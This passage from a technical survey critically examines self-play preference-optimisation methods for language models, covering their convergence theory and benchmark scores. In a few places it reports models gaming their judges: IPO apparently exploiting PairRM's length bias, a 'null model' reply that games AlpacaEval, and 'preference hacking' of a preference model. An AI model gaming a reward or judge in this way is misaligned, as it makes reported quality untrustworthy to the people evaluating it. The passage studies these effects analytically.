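1. The trainer samples pairs in which one answer comes from an earlier policy and the other from an "explorer" policy, and estimates how often each answer beats the current policy.
2. The new policy minimises an INPO-type loss on all the pairs so far, plus a term that rewards it for keeping its recent answers likely, which holds it close to the previous policy.
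3. The trainer looks for a new explorer, one whose answers would reveal the largest disagreement between the new policy and some alternative that the data have not yet ruled out.

With these steps, the total regret grows like $\sqrt T$ without the exponential. The analysis still assumes a finite set of possible policies and requires that, except near the equilibrium, the exact update of any policy in the set is also in the set. It also bounds how much the log-probabilities of any two policies can differ.

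The result is an improvement in theory but gives no useful guarantee at the scale of a training run. In the proof, round $t$ takes about $t^3$ comparisons, or a million in round 100. At $\tau=0.0025$, even with the most favourable values of the other constants, the bound on total regret exceeds the number of rounds, $T$, until $T$ passes $10^{14}$. A variant that does use a minimax solver has a bound proportional to $\log T/\tau$ on the sum of the gaps. Even if every other factor were one, this bound would guarantee an average gap of 0.1 in the regularised game only after about 43,000 rounds.

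DENPO, the version for language models, replaces the search for an explorer with a surrogate that takes little compute, and the minimisation with a few gradient steps, so the theorem does not cover it. ENPO's theory is better treated as a reason to try exploration than as a guarantee about DENPO. At the largest step size, DENPO stayed above its starting model, while INPO fell below. But DENPO adds both exploration and the stabilising term, so that result alone cannot show which of them helped.

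### Learning from one comparison at a time

Most of the last-iterate convergence theorems assume gradient feedback, in which a player learns how every option would have done. In language-model training, each preference judgement covers only the answers the model gave. This is bandit feedback, in which a player learns only the result of the option it played.

Last-iterate rates are much slower under bandit feedback. For matrix games in which each player sees only the payoff of the two sampled options, the first rate, from 2023, was $T^{-1/8}$. Cai and colleagues improved it to $T^{-1/5}$, and Fiegel and colleagues proved in 2025 that no method can beat $T^{-1/3}$ in this setting. Maiti, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics*, reach $T^{-1/4}$, but their players see the exact expected payoff of the mixed strategies they chose, which corresponds to observing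 a policy's true win rate rather than one verdict. They warn that the two settings are not directly comparable.

Ignoring factors that grow with the number of answers, reaching a gap of 0.1 takes 100,000 comparisons at a rate of $T^{-1/5}$, and 1,000 even at the $T^{-1/3}$ limit. These numbers apply to one game, which for a language model means one prompt. SPPO compares five answers to each prompt, which makes ten pairs.

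The method of Maiti and colleagues also shows what a last-iterate guarantee requires here. Each player stays close to the running average of an optimistic learner's strategies and makes small random deviations to estimate payoffs. Phase $t$ lasts about $t^3$ rounds. For a language model, the running average is again a mixture of many models.

The players in these theorems must learn without seeing their opponent's choices, whereas a self-play trainer sees both answers and can pool all the verdicts. With a fixed short list of answers, the trainer could compare every pair many times and solve the estimated game directly. The error would then shrink like $1/\sqrt T$, and the lower bound of $T^{-1/3}$ does not apply to this procedure. The main obstacle to using it for language models is the large number of possible answers.

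### Networks in place of tables

The proofs treat a policy as a table with a separate entry for each answer, or assume that the network can represent every exact update. Wu and colleagues list this assumption among their limitations, along with the need for data that cover the possible inputs well. When the assumption fails, one can expect at most convergence to somewhere near the target.

Li and colleagues prove a result of that kind for RLHF with safety constraints. The policy maximises a helpfulness reward while keeping one or more safety rewards above a threshold. Each threshold has a multiplier that rises when the safety reward is below the threshold and falls when it is above, which makes training a game between the policy and the multipliers. The KL penalty makes the objective strongly concave in the policy, but the objective is linear in the multipliers, so simple alternating updates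 may circle as MWU does. Li and colleagues illustrate this problem with a game that has no penalty, in which each update multiplies the distance from equilibrium by a factor slightly above one.

The remedy is an optimistic update for both the policy and the multipliers. With exact updates, the last policy converges to the optimum. With a parameterised policy, it converges only to a neighbourhood of the optimum, whose size depends on estimation error and on the bias from the limited policy class. The theorem doesn't transfer directly to the preference game, because its rewards follow Bradley-Terry and the policy's opponent is a short list of multipliers. But convergence to a neighbourhood is a more realistic guarantee for a network than exact convergence.

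Whether such a guarantee is useful depends on the size of the neighbourhood. In the preference game, the gap is at most the square root of twice the KL from the equilibrium, so using this bound to guarantee a gap of at most 0.1 requires a KL of at most 0.005 nats. The KL of a whole answer is the sum of the expected KL at each token, so a 500-token answer allows an average of only 0.00001 nats per token. A larger error might be harmless if it only shifts probability between nearly tied answers, but the KL bound could not show that the gap is still within 0.1.

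### A judge that differs from people

All of these theorems concern the game that the training judge defines. In Wu and colleagues' runs, the judge was PairRM, a preference model with 0.4 billion parameters. PairRM rated the third-round IPO model above the third-round SPPO model, but GPT-4 ranked them the other way round. Wu and colleagues suspect that IPO exploited PairRM's preference for long answers.

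Ahmed and colleagues account for error in the estimated preferences by letting the opponent choose the preference probabilities as well as its own policy. The chosen probabilities must stay within a total divergence $\rho$ of the estimated ones. For each prompt, that divergence is the sum, over all pairs of answers, of the KL between the chosen and the estimated probability. One can set $\rho$ from the amount of data so that the allowed probabilities include every preference model consistent with the data. A policy that does well in this game has a guaranteed win rate under all of these models.

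Solving the game exactly is hard because the opponent's two choices multiply each other and the remaining problem is to minimise a concave function. Ahmed and colleagues therefore solve an easier game, which replaces the hard limit on the divergence with a penalty with coefficient $\gamma$. They prove that the gap of the average policy in this substitute game shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$. Apart from an adjustable truncation error, the value of the substitute never exceeds that of the original, so a high value in the substitute still guarantees a high value in the original, up to that error.

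The guarantee can be loose when the KL penalty is small. The proof requires a smallest multiplier of at least $1/(4\tau)$, and the substitute may understate the guaranteed value by up to $\rho$ times that multiplier. To keep this loss below 0.05 at $\tau=0.0025$, $\rho$ can be at most 0.0005. This allows an error of about 1.6 percentage points on a single pair of nearly tied answers, provided there is no error on any other pair. At $\tau=0.25$, the same calculation allows about 16 points. A further condition makes the substitute exact, which removes the loss.

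In their summarisation experiments, Ahmed and colleagues found that outside judges preferred the robust policy to the Nash-MD policy in five of six configurations, but they state that their experiments do not verify any guarantee.

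## SPPO, INPO and other self-play methods against DPO and RLHF

The convergence theorems guarantee almost nothing about a model trained for three rounds with the step sizes used in practice. The case for self-play methods on language models therefore rests on benchmark scores, most of them assigned by GPT-4 models acting as judges.

### How the scores arise

AlpacaEval 2.0 compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, on 805 prompts chosen to resemble what users asked an early chatbot demo. A judge based on GPT-4 Turbo gives the probability that it prefers the tested model's answer, and the average over prompts is the win rate. GPT-4 Turbo itself scores 50% by construction.

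The judge favours long answers. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, told GPT-4 Turbo to be as concise as possible, and its win rate fell to 22.9%. When they asked for as much detail as possible, it rose to 64.3%. To correct for this, they fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts on each model:

$$P(\text{model wins on } x) = \sigma\Big(q + \phi\,\tanh\frac{\Delta(x)}{s} + \psi\,\gamma_x\Big).$$

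Here $q$ is the model's overall strength against the opponent, $\Delta(x)$ is the difference in length between the two answers and $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference. The prompt's difficulty, $\gamma_x$, comes from a joint fit over all models on the leaderboard. The length-controlled win rate is the prediction with the $\phi$ term removed, averaged over the prompts. It estimates how often the model would win if both answers always had the same length.

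The correction raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, but it doesn't remove the length effect. With the same two instructions, GPT-4 Turbo's score still ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%, and Claude 2.1's from 18.2% to 30.3%. These ranges are wider than most differences between training methods in this literature.

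The regression can only learn $\phi$ for a model whose answers are sometimes shorter and sometimes longer than the opponent's. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval does not check this condition, and that its estimates may be poor where the condition fails. GPT-4 Turbo's answers average 2,049 characters. A model that averages 2,700 rarely gives a shorter answer than GPT-4 Turbo, so its corrected score depends more on extrapolation.

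Arena-Hard uses harder questions. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) grouped 200,000 Chatbot Arena prompts by topic, had GPT-4 Turbo grade them on seven qualities such as specificity and complexity, and kept 500. A judge compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline, such as an early GPT-4, on a five-point scale and in both orders. The win rates come from fitting a Bradley-Terry model, so papers that reject this model for training still use it in their Arena-Hard scores.

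MT-Bench consists of 80 two-turn conversations, and GPT-4 grades each reply on its own. It separates models poorly. Among 20 leading models, Li, Chiang and colleagues found that 23% of pairs had non-overlapping confidence intervals for their scores on MT-Bench, compared with 83% on length-controlled AlpacaEval and 87% on Arena-Hard. They also found a rank correlation of 0.92 between length-controlled AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena, lower than the 0.98 that Dubois and colleagues measured on a larger group of models. Two fine-tuned versions of one 7-billion-parameter model are usually much closer in quality than the models in these tests.

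Some papers also report head-to-head win rates between the trained models, scored by the preference model used in training or by a separate judge. These win rates are the closest to what the theorems cover, because the duality gap depends on how a policy performs against opponents.

A win rate on 805 prompts has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points near 50% ($\sqrt{0.25/805}$) and about 1.6 points near 28%. The difference between two scores near 28% has an error of about 2.2 points if the models' results on each prompt are independent, and probably less because both models answer the same prompts. On Arena-Hard's 500 prompts, a score near 25% has an error of about 1.9 points. These errors reflect only the choice of prompts. Retraining a model with another random seed adds variation, which most of these papers do not measure.

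Preference-optimisation papers still rely on the same benchmarks in 2026. *S-SPPO* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, ICML 2026) reports all three. Tsai and colleagues report AlpacaEval, but they use GPT-4o as both judge and opponent, so their scores are not comparable with standard AlpacaEval scores. They also cite a 2025 result in which a "null model", which gives the same adversarially written reply to every prompt, reaches a length-controlled win rate of 86.5%. Training that isn't designed to game the judge will not find that reply by accident, but the exploit shows how far the judge's verdict can depart from quality. The standard opponent also dates from November 2023. Beating it more often is a reasonable sign of progress for a 7-billion-parameter model, but weak evidence about today's strongest models.

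### SPPO on Mistral-7B

Wu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 for three rounds on about 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. They discarded the dataset's answers and used PairRM to judge the model's own. They took this design from the company Snorkel, which had trained the same base model with three rounds of iterative DPO and the same judge.

Wu and colleagues compared SPPO with two DPO baselines, the model that Snorkel published and their own iterative DPO run. They also ran iterative IPO, changing only the loss between their runs. For each of the three losses, they chose the hyperparameters that gave the highest win rate under PairRM.

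| model | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | AlpacaEval, raw | mean length (characters) | MT-Bench | GSM8K (school maths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| starting model | 17.11 | 14.72 | 1,676 | 7.51 | 41.93 |
| Snorkel's DPO, round 3 | 26.39 | 30.22 | 2,736 | 7.58 | 36.77 |
| DPO, round 1 | 23.81 | 20.44 | 1,723 | 7.02 | 40.33 |
| DPO, round 2 | 24.23 | 24.46 | 2,028 | 7.06 | 39.95 |
| DPO, round 3 | 22.30 | 23.39 | 2,189 | 7.09 | 32.30 |
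| IPO, round 1 | 23.78 | 20.77 | 1,693 | – | 43.75 |
| IPO, round 2 | 21.08 | 23.38 | 2,660 | – | 39.20 |
| IPO, round 3 | 20.06 | 22.47 | 2,760 | – | 37.45 |
| SPPO, round 1 | 24.79 | 23.51 | 1,855 | 7.21 | 43.82 |
| SPPO, round 2 | 26.89 | 27.62 | 2,019 | 7.49 | 44.35 |
| SPPO, round 3 | 28.53 | 31.02 | 2,163 | 7.59 | 42.68 |

SPPO's final model has the best AlpacaEval score. It leads the SPPO paper's own third-round DPO model by 6.2 points, nearly three standard errors, and Snorkel's DPO model by 2.1 points, about one standard error. The two DPO models are 4.1 points apart, although they share a base model, prompt set, judge and number of rounds. The best round of the SPPO paper's DPO run scored 24.23, which is still 2.2 points below Snorkel's model. Running DPO differently therefore changed the score at least as much as replacing Snorkel's DPO with SPPO did.

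The other benchmarks also suggest that Wu and colleagues' own DPO run was a weak baseline. It scored below the starting model on MT-Bench and lost nearly ten points on GSM8K. Snorkel's model scored slightly above the starting model on MT-Bench, almost level with SPPO. On Arena-Hard, Wu and colleagues report Snorkel's model but not their own DPO run. SPPO scored 18.7, 20.4 and 23.3 over its three rounds, compared with 12.6 for the starting model and 20.7 for Snorkel's. SPPO's final lead over Snorkel's model is again about one standard error.

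SPPO's MT-Bench score also dipped in the first round, from 7.51 to 7.21, and recovered by the third. Wu and colleagues say they are not certain why. Most of the loss was in the second turn, where the score fell from 7.25 to 6.79. Their DPO run fell further there, to 6.58. Training on single questions could explain this, but Snorkel's model was also trained on single questions and scored 7.33 on the second turn. MT-Bench has few questions, so some of the dip may also be noise.

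SPPO, DPO and IPO scored within a point of one another in the first round. In later rounds, SPPO kept improving while DPO stalled and IPO declined. As IPO's scores fell, its answers grew from 1,693 characters to 2,760. The paper's text gives IPO a score of 25.45 and an average length of 2,654, but neither figure matches any row of its table.

### SPPO against IPO

The comparison with IPO is the most informative one in the paper, because the two losses are so similar. Let $u$ and $v$ be the winner's and loser's log-ratios to the current policy, each divided by $\eta$. With one pair and a certain verdict, the SPPO loss is $(u-\tfrac12)^2+(v+\tfrac12)^2$, and a little algebra turns it into

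$$\tfrac12\,(u-v-1)^2 + \tfrac12\,(u+v)^2.$$

The first term is half the IPO loss that Wu and colleagues used. SPPO adds the second term, which keeps the two log-ratios balanced around zero. In the experiments, SPPO also used estimated win rates instead of treating each verdict as certain, so the second term is the main difference but not the only one.

*When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?*, a 2025 paper that reduces training losses to a standard form, concludes that SPPO and DPO optimise the same objective. It reaches this conclusion by keeping only the difference between the two log-ratios, which drops the second term. In Wu and colleagues' data, that term, or something that came with it, added 8.5 points on AlpacaEval by the third round.

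The average-iterate guarantee cannot explain this difference, because exact iterative IPO takes the same MWU steps as exact SPPO and the theorem covers both. The two methods still had the highest and lowest scores in the table. The balancing term is a more likely cause, perhaps because it stops the model from drifting towards long answers that PairRM rates well.

Under PairRM, the judge used in training, each round's model beat the previous round's for every loss, and SPPO and IPO both beat DPO in every round. IPO also beat SPPO in the third round under PairRM, but its final model did worse than SPPO's on AlpacaEval.

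The scores also barely depended on whether SPPO estimated win rates from all five sampled answers ($K=5$) or only from the chosen winner and loser ($K=2$).

| | round 1 | round 2 | round 3 | mean length, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $K=5$ | 24.79 | 26.89 | 28.53 | 2,163 |
| $K=2$ | 23.85 | 26.91 | 28.26 | 1,961 |

The final length-controlled scores differ by 0.27 points, far less than the sampling error. If SPPO worked by following the MWU update closely, a worse estimate of the quantity in its exponent should lower performance. The raw win rate fell from 31.0% to 28.2%, but the answers were also shorter.

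PairRM can also raise the score without further training of the language model. When Wu and colleagues drew 16 answers per prompt from the starting model and used PairRM to pick the best, the length-controlled win rate rose from 17.11% to 22.45%. This gain is nearly half that from three rounds of SPPO, and the resulting score is slightly above that of the third round of their own DPO run. The same selection raised the SPPO model's win rate from 28.53% to 32.13%. They take this as a sign that training had not over-optimised against PairRM, since PairRM could still pick out better answers.

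### Llama 3 and S-SPPO

The same recipe gave a bigger gain on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which rose from 22.92% to 31.73%, 35.15% and 38.77% in successive rounds. The total gain of 15.9 points is too large to be sampling error. But Wu and colleagues ran no DPO or IPO baseline on this model, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the SPPO loss from the general effect of three rounds of fresh, judged answers.

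A comparison from outside the paper is less favourable to SPPO. Tsai and colleagues cite a score of 44.7% on the public AlpacaEval leaderboard for SimPO, a 2024 offline method that drops the reference policy and compares the average log-probability per token of the two answers. SimPO started from the same Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Both sources put Llama 3 70B Instruct at 34.4%, so the scores appear to be on the same scale. If so, SimPO, which has no equilibrium guarantee, leads SPPO by about 6 points.

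Chen, Zhu and colleagues found that PairRM, which supplies SPPO's training signal, often scores one of two answers as the decisive winner even when they mean nearly the same thing. SPPO then pushes the model hard to tell them apart. To fix this, their version, S-SPPO, measures how similar the two answers are with an external text-embedding model and moves the training target closer to a tie as similarity rises. It also adds a loss term that pushes apart the model's own internal representations of the two answers.

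The first change alters the game that training tries to solve by multiplying each pair's margin by one minus the similarity between the two answers. This factor is never negative, so the preferred answer in a pair stays preferred unless the margin shrinks to zero. An answer that beat all the others therefore still does, provided it is not a near-copy of one of them. If preferences are cyclic, the equilibrium can change. Chen, Zhu and colleagues prove that the changed game is still constant-sum and extend the average-iterate convergence rate to it, but the scores are again for the final policy.

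They scored the models with two versions of the AlpacaEval judge.

| final model | GPT-4 judge | GPT-4 Turbo judge |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, starting model | 17.11 | 18.84 |
| Mistral-7B, SPPO | 28.53 | 34.90 |
| Mistral-7B, S-SPPO | 30.84 | 36.13 |
| Llama-3-8B, starting model | 22.92 | 28.31 |
| Llama-3-8B, SPPO | 38.77 | 44.79 |
| Llama-3-8B, S-SPPO | 40.95 | 47.46 |

The GPT-4 Turbo judge's scores give the fairer comparison, because Chen, Zhu and colleagues evaluated the released SPPO models themselves with that judge, but copied SPPO's scores for the other judge from Wu and colleagues. S-SPPO leads by 1.2 points on Mistral and 2.7 on Llama, at most about one standard error. It leads on both base models with both judges, which makes a small real improvement plausible. On Llama, the target correction alone scored 46.2% and the representation term alone 45.2%, against 44.8% for neither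 and 47.5% for both. These scores are too close to rank from single runs.

The choice of judge had a larger effect than the choice between SPPO and S-SPPO. SPPO's gain over the starting Mistral model was 11.4 points with one judge and 16.1 with the other. S-SPPO raised Mistral's length-controlled win rate from 17.11% to 30.84%, a factor of 1.8. Chen, Zhu and colleagues write that S-SPPO effectively doubled this rate from 14.72%, but that figure is the starting model's raw win rate.

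S-SPPO was motivated partly by SPPO getting worse with more rounds on Llama 3. Over three rounds, SPPO's Arena-Hard score went from 31.0 to 30.1 to 29.8, and its MT-Bench average fell from 8.01 to 7.93. The S-SPPO paper calls the Arena-Hard decline a severe collapse, but the drop of 1.2 points is well below the standard error of about 2 points for a single score. Still, SPPO's steady rise on AlpacaEval did not carry over to these two benchmarks after the first round. S-SPPO finished higher on both, at 31.5 and 8.22.

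The DPO and IPO rows in the S-SPPO paper's main table match those of Wu and colleagues in every digit, so they are the same runs. S-SPPO's lead over them therefore adds no independent evidence about how well DPO or IPO can perform.

### Nash-MD against RLHF on summarisation

Munos and colleagues compared Nash-MD with RLHF on summarising Reddit posts. All the policies started from the same fine-tuned T5X-L model and trained for 10,000 steps. The self-play methods used a preference model with 3 billion parameters as the judge, and RLHF used a reward model of the same size, both trained on 92,820 human comparisons. On test data, the preference model matched the human choice about 78% of the time and the reward model about 76%, so the Nash methods also had a slightly better judge.

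The language-model version of Nash-MD takes one gradient step where the theory requires a full minimisation. It samples the opponent's answers from a token-by-token mixture of the current and reference policies. A weight of 0 on the reference gives plain self-play, and a weight of 1 makes the reference the only opponent. In the table, PaLM 2 Large, a much larger model that was not used in training, judges every column except the third.

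| policy | win rate against the fine-tuned model | win rate against RLHF, training judge with KL penalty | win rate against RLHF | best opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 99.0% | – | – | 59.8% |
| self-play (weight 0) | 98.3% | 74.1% | 48.9% | 59.2% |
| Nash-MD, weight 0.125 | 98.2% | 76.9% | 59.8% | 47.0% |
| Nash-MD, weight 0.25 | 98.9% | 75.2% | 51.9% | 57.5% |
| Nash-MD, weight 0.375 | 98.7% | 74.4% | 56.1% | 53.0% |
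| Nash-MD, weight 0.5 | 98.5% | 66.1% | 50.1% | 63.1% |
| Nash-MD, weight 0.75 | 96.5% | 34.0% | 28.4% | 76.2% |
| reference as only opponent (weight 1) | 94.3% | 16.7% | 14.8% | 85.2% |

The best Nash-MD policy beats RLHF 59.8% of the time (95% interval about ±2.3 points), and no other policy among the 14 in the tournament beat it. The tournament results also give a lower bound on each policy's duality gap under PaLM 2's preferences, which is 0.20 for RLHF and 0.18 for self-play. They give no evidence of a gap for the best Nash-MD policy, though an untested opponent could still beat it.

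The tournament also shows that win rates against a fixed opponent can be misleading. Against the fine-tuned model, RLHF had the highest win rate, 99.0%, with the best Nash-MD policy slightly behind. The policy trained only to beat the fine-tuned model had the lowest win rate against it, 94.3%, and lost badly to every other policy. Munos and colleagues suspect that it had overfitted the preference model, which they call preference hacking.

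The result is limited evidence for the last-iterate theory. Win rates against RLHF did not change smoothly with the weight: they were 59.8%, 51.9% and 56.1% at weights of 0.125, 0.25 and 0.375. With intervals of 2.3 points, chance in the judging is an unlikely explanation, so differences between training runs probably moved the results by several points. Munos and colleagues also chose the best weight from the same tournament they report, so the best policy's true advantage is probably smaller than 9.8 points.

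Most of the lead under the training judge also disappeared when PaLM 2 was the judge. Plain self-play, which has no last-iterate guarantee, beat RLHF 74% of the time in the training game but 49% of the time under PaLM 2. The penalty included in the training measure may explain some of that drop.

The experiment also tested Nash-EMA, a variant of self-play that averages the weights of past models as a substitute for averaging their policies that takes less computation. The two weight-averaged policies won 47.7% and 51.0% of comparisons with RLHF, no better than plain self-play. Munos and colleagues suggest that averaging weights may approximate averaging policies poorly here.

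### DNO and its teacher answers

Rosset and colleagues report the largest gain of the early self-play papers. Their largest DNO run raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on length-controlled AlpacaEval from 7% to 33% in six rounds. But in each round GPT-4 Turbo graded the model's answers and also supplied a competing answer. SPPO used no answers from a stronger model. DNO's score therefore reflects distillation from GPT-4 Turbo as well as self-play. AlpacaEval also uses GPT-4 Turbo both as the opponent and as the model behind its judge.

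Tsai and colleagues ran their rebuilt version of DNO on two other models to find out which parts matter. With GPT-4o grading and supplying the extra answers, three rounds raised the benchmark score of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 31.7% to 45.3% and that of Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 from 6.8% to 18.4%. This is the clearest independent confirmation that one of these procedures raises benchmark scores on more than one base model.

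In separate ablation runs, three changes each lowered the score by 6 to 10 points: removing the teacher's answers, dropping pairs from earlier rounds, and keeping only the pairs that the teacher's answer won. Varying the number of answers sampled from the model from one to seven per prompt moved the score by at most 2.1 points, about the size of the sampling error. The game-theoretic argument does not involve the teacher's answers but does depend on the current policy, which more samples should capture better.

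GPT-4o was the teacher, the grader, the opponent and the final judge, which probably inflated the gains. Tsai and colleagues cite work from 2026 which found that a judge favours models trained on data from itself or a closely related model. When they replaced GPT-4o as the grader with an open-weight model from the student's own family, Llama kept 62% of its gain and Mistral 82%. The lost gain, about 5 points for Llama and 2 for Mistral, could come from a weaker grader or from losing the judge's favouritism, and the experiment does not separate the two. They also did not run the obvious control of fine-tuning the model directly on the teacher's answers.

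### INPO

Among self-play methods that train without a proprietary model, INPO has the highest published score, except for SPPO variants evaluated with the judge that gives higher scores. *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* reports 42.6% on length-controlled AlpacaEval and 37.8% on Arena-Hard. INPO starts from a Llama-3-8B model that has had only supervised fine-tuning and uses an open-weight pairwise preference model as its judge.

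The stated relative improvement over earlier online methods, iterative DPO and SPPO, is at least 27.7%, so neither scored above about 33.4% on AlpacaEval or 29.6% on Arena-Hard. The 9-point lead on AlpacaEval is about four standard errors, so chance in the choice of prompts does not explain it.

The published SPPO score for Llama 3 is 38.8%, above that ceiling, so the SPPO entry in the comparison cannot be the published model. The published model started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained with PPO and DPO. A run that starts from a supervised model has to improve much more to reach the same score. INPO scores 3.8 points above the published SPPO model, a relative improvement of about 10%, but the two models differ in both starting point and preference model. INPO's KL penalty, its loss or a better preference model could each be responsible for the gain.

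The comparison with SimPO has the same problem. SimPO's 44.7% is 2.1 points above INPO's score, but SimPO started from the stronger instruction-tuned model. The only fair conclusion from these numbers is that an offline method without a game, given a good starting point, reaches the same range as the best self-play runs. INPO's scores also depend heavily on the step size, as Nan and colleagues' runs showed.

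### How strong the DPO and PPO baselines were

Iterative DPO is the main baseline in most of these papers, and its results vary with who runs it. Snorkel's model and the DPO run of Wu and colleagues differ by 4 points on AlpacaEval and half a point on MT-Bench. SPPO does worse outside its own paper. Tsai and colleagues ran SPPO and online DPO on UltraFeedback, tuning only the learning rate, and both finished below the starting model. They sensibly draw no conclusion about either method. Taken at face value, though, the tables in these papers would show both that SPPO beats DPO and that it is worse than no training.

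*Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026), which proposes training on a small, heavily filtered set of examples, is another paper that trains SPPO for three rounds as a baseline, with 60,000 prompts and PairRM. Its reinforcement learning baseline, REINFORCE++, uses 10,000 prompts and rewards from PairRM, so the two baselines differ in the amount of data as well as the method.

Most of this literature lacks a well-tuned PPO baseline. Wu and colleagues avoided PPO because it takes more effort to run stably on large language models. Neither they, nor Chen, Zhu and colleagues, nor Tsai and colleagues use it as a baseline. The RLHF baseline of Munos and colleagues is a policy gradient with a KL penalty, without PPO's clipped updates. They tried five KL coefficients for this baseline, and four coefficients and nine mixture weights for Nash-MD. The baseline was competent, with a 99% win rate against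 the fine-tuned model, but they tested it on a small model and one summarisation task.

This gap matters because PPO's performance depends strongly on such details. In 2024 Shusheng Xu and colleagues reported that carefully tuned PPO beat DPO in every test they ran, from dialogue to competitive programming. Their study predates most of the self-play results and includes none of these methods, but it means that a method that beats DPO may not beat RLHF.

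Developers of open models have mostly chosen DPO for the preference stage. Zephyr popularised the recipe in 2023, using supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's answers followed by DPO on UltraFeedback. Meta trained Llama 3.1 (2024) with several rounds of DPO and reported that DPO needed less compute than PPO and did better on instruction-following. The Allen Institute for AI trained Tülu 3 (2024) with DPO and then reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. None of the three uses SPPO, INPO or Nash-MD. Meta's repeated rounds, with fresh preference data collected on the latest models, come closest to self-play, but as the analysis of iterative DPO showed, no theorem guarantees that they reach an equilibrium.

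## Last-iterate methods tested on language models

With exact updates, a last-iterate method starts to outperform plain self-play late in training, when the final policy of plain self-play begins to cycle and that of the last-iterate method converges. Testing for this advantage on a language model requires a long run, a training judge whose preferences can cycle, and a comparison of final models as well as best ones. Most published experiments run for a few rounds and compare quality at the end. The 2024 experiment with COMAL, which ran for 42 rounds, comes closest to such a test.

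### Replacing the opponent between rounds

Wang and colleagues first tried MPO on safety, because it is a single, well-defined dimension. They fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model from Google, on the Alpaca instruction dataset, and trained a second Gemma-2B as the preference model. On RewardBench, which tests whether a model can pick the better of two answers, the preference model was right 81.4% of the time on safety but only 42.3% on hard chat questions, where guessing would score 50%. They then ran three rounds of MPO, each on a third of the prompts from two safety datasets.

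Two outside models judged the results. A public cost model gave each answer a score, with lower scores for safer answers, and GPT-4o compared each trained model with the fine-tuned starting model.

| model | cost, PKU-SafeRLHF | cost, HH-Harmless | GPT-4o: wins | losses | ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| starting model | 6.37 | 11.33 | – | – | – |
| MPO, round 1 | −3.76 | 4.93 | 51.8% | 21.7% | 26.5% |
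| MPO, round 2 | −8.96 | −0.87 | 69.9% | 10.8% | 19.3% |
| MPO, round 3 | −11.38 | −3.86 | 79.5% | 9.6% | 10.9% |
| MPO without self-play | −4.18 | 6.41 | 30.1% | 15.7% | 54.2% |

The GPT-4o percentages all match whole-number counts out of 83, so the test apparently had 83 questions, which gives each win rate a standard error of 4 to 5 points. The rise from round 2 to round 3 is eight questions and could be luck, but the rise over all three rounds is not. The judges are also less independent of the training than they look because, judging by the dataset's name, the preference model's training data included safety comparisons from the same PKU project that produced the cost model.

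The run without self-play used the same number of prompts but kept the starting model as its opponent throughout. On PKU-SafeRLHF it ended about level with self-play after one round, and on the other two measures it ended below that. A limit on how far training against a frozen opponent can move the model may explain this. With $\tau=0.2$, exact training against a frozen reference can raise the odds of one answer over another by a factor of at most $e^{5}$, about 148, however long it runs. Replacing both models after every round raises that cap to $e^{15}$ over three rounds, or about 3 million. An answer that already beats the starting model 95% of the time also has almost nothing left to gain against it. Wang and colleagues call this overfitting to the opponent. The result agrees with the summarisation tournament of Munos and colleagues, in which the policy trained only against the reference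 came last.

Another run kept the reference fixed throughout training and did clearly worse than standard MPO. Wang and colleagues reasonably take this as confirmation of the theory, since a fixed reference leads only to the equilibrium of the regularised game. The ablation is good evidence for moving the reference but little evidence about cycling, because a fixed reference also stops the policy short of the equilibrium when one answer beats all the others, and MPO as implemented takes plain MWU steps.

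The results for MPO-RT, the variant that puts the KL penalty in the reward, are also hard to compare with MPO's. Its cost on PKU-SafeRLHF went from 4.36 to 0.83 to −4.81 over the three rounds, barely better than MPO without self-play. But Wang and colleagues cut the penalty coefficient from 0.2 to 0.02 for MPO-RT, so the two runs were not solving the same regularised games. A weaker penalty should let the policy move farther in each round, but it moved less, which suggests that the optimisation caused the weak result.

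### MPO on general ability

For a broader test, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B and ran four rounds of MPO on 30,000 mixed prompts. They then tested the model on the Open LLM Leaderboard v2, a set of six hard benchmarks with fixed correct answers.

| model | average | BBH (reasoning) | IFEval (following instructions) | MuSR (multi-step reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| starting model | 33.16 | 48.54 | 41.63 | 42.32 |
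| round 1 | 33.75 | 50.72 | 41.61 | 42.25 |
| round 2 | 33.72 | 50.30 | 42.36 | 41.93 |
| round 3 | 33.84 | 51.22 | 42.75 | 40.61 |
| round 4 | 33.95 | 51.38 | 42.97 | 40.87 |

The total gain is 0.79 points, three quarters of which came in the first round. BBH accounts for most of it, and the average of the other five benchmarks rises by less than 0.4 points. Preference training is not supposed to teach a model new facts, so a flat result here is reassuring about side effects but is not evidence about convergence.

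The comparison with PPO and iterative DPO used a different benchmark, MixEval-Hard, which mixes real user queries with questions from existing tests. MPO scored higher than PPO and two versions of iterative DPO, one that picked the best of four sampled answers and one that picked the best of eight. Iterative DPO generally did better than PPO, and sampling more answers improved its results. The baselines' reward model was about as accurate as MPO's preference model, within 2 points in every RewardBench category, so a difference in accuracy between the two probably doesn't explain MPO's higher score.

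Tuning might have affected the comparison. Wang and colleagues ran PPO with the default settings of an existing codebase, apart from a few changes to match MPO, and ran iterative DPO with its default settings except for the maximum length. In a 2024 study by Shusheng Xu and colleagues, carefully tuned PPO beat DPO in every test, which is a reason to be wary of a comparison in which default PPO comes last.

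### Forty-two rounds

Liu and colleagues ran COMAL for much longer on a smaller model, Alibaba's Qwen2-1.5B, after fine-tuning it on a dialogue dataset. Six rounds covered the UltraFeedback prompts once, and the judgements came from Llama-3-OffsetBias-8B, a pairwise preference model. A full run took nearly nine days on eight GPUs.

The same preference model then compared the trained models on the 805 AlpacaEval prompts, so the results measure performance in the game that COMAL was trained to play.

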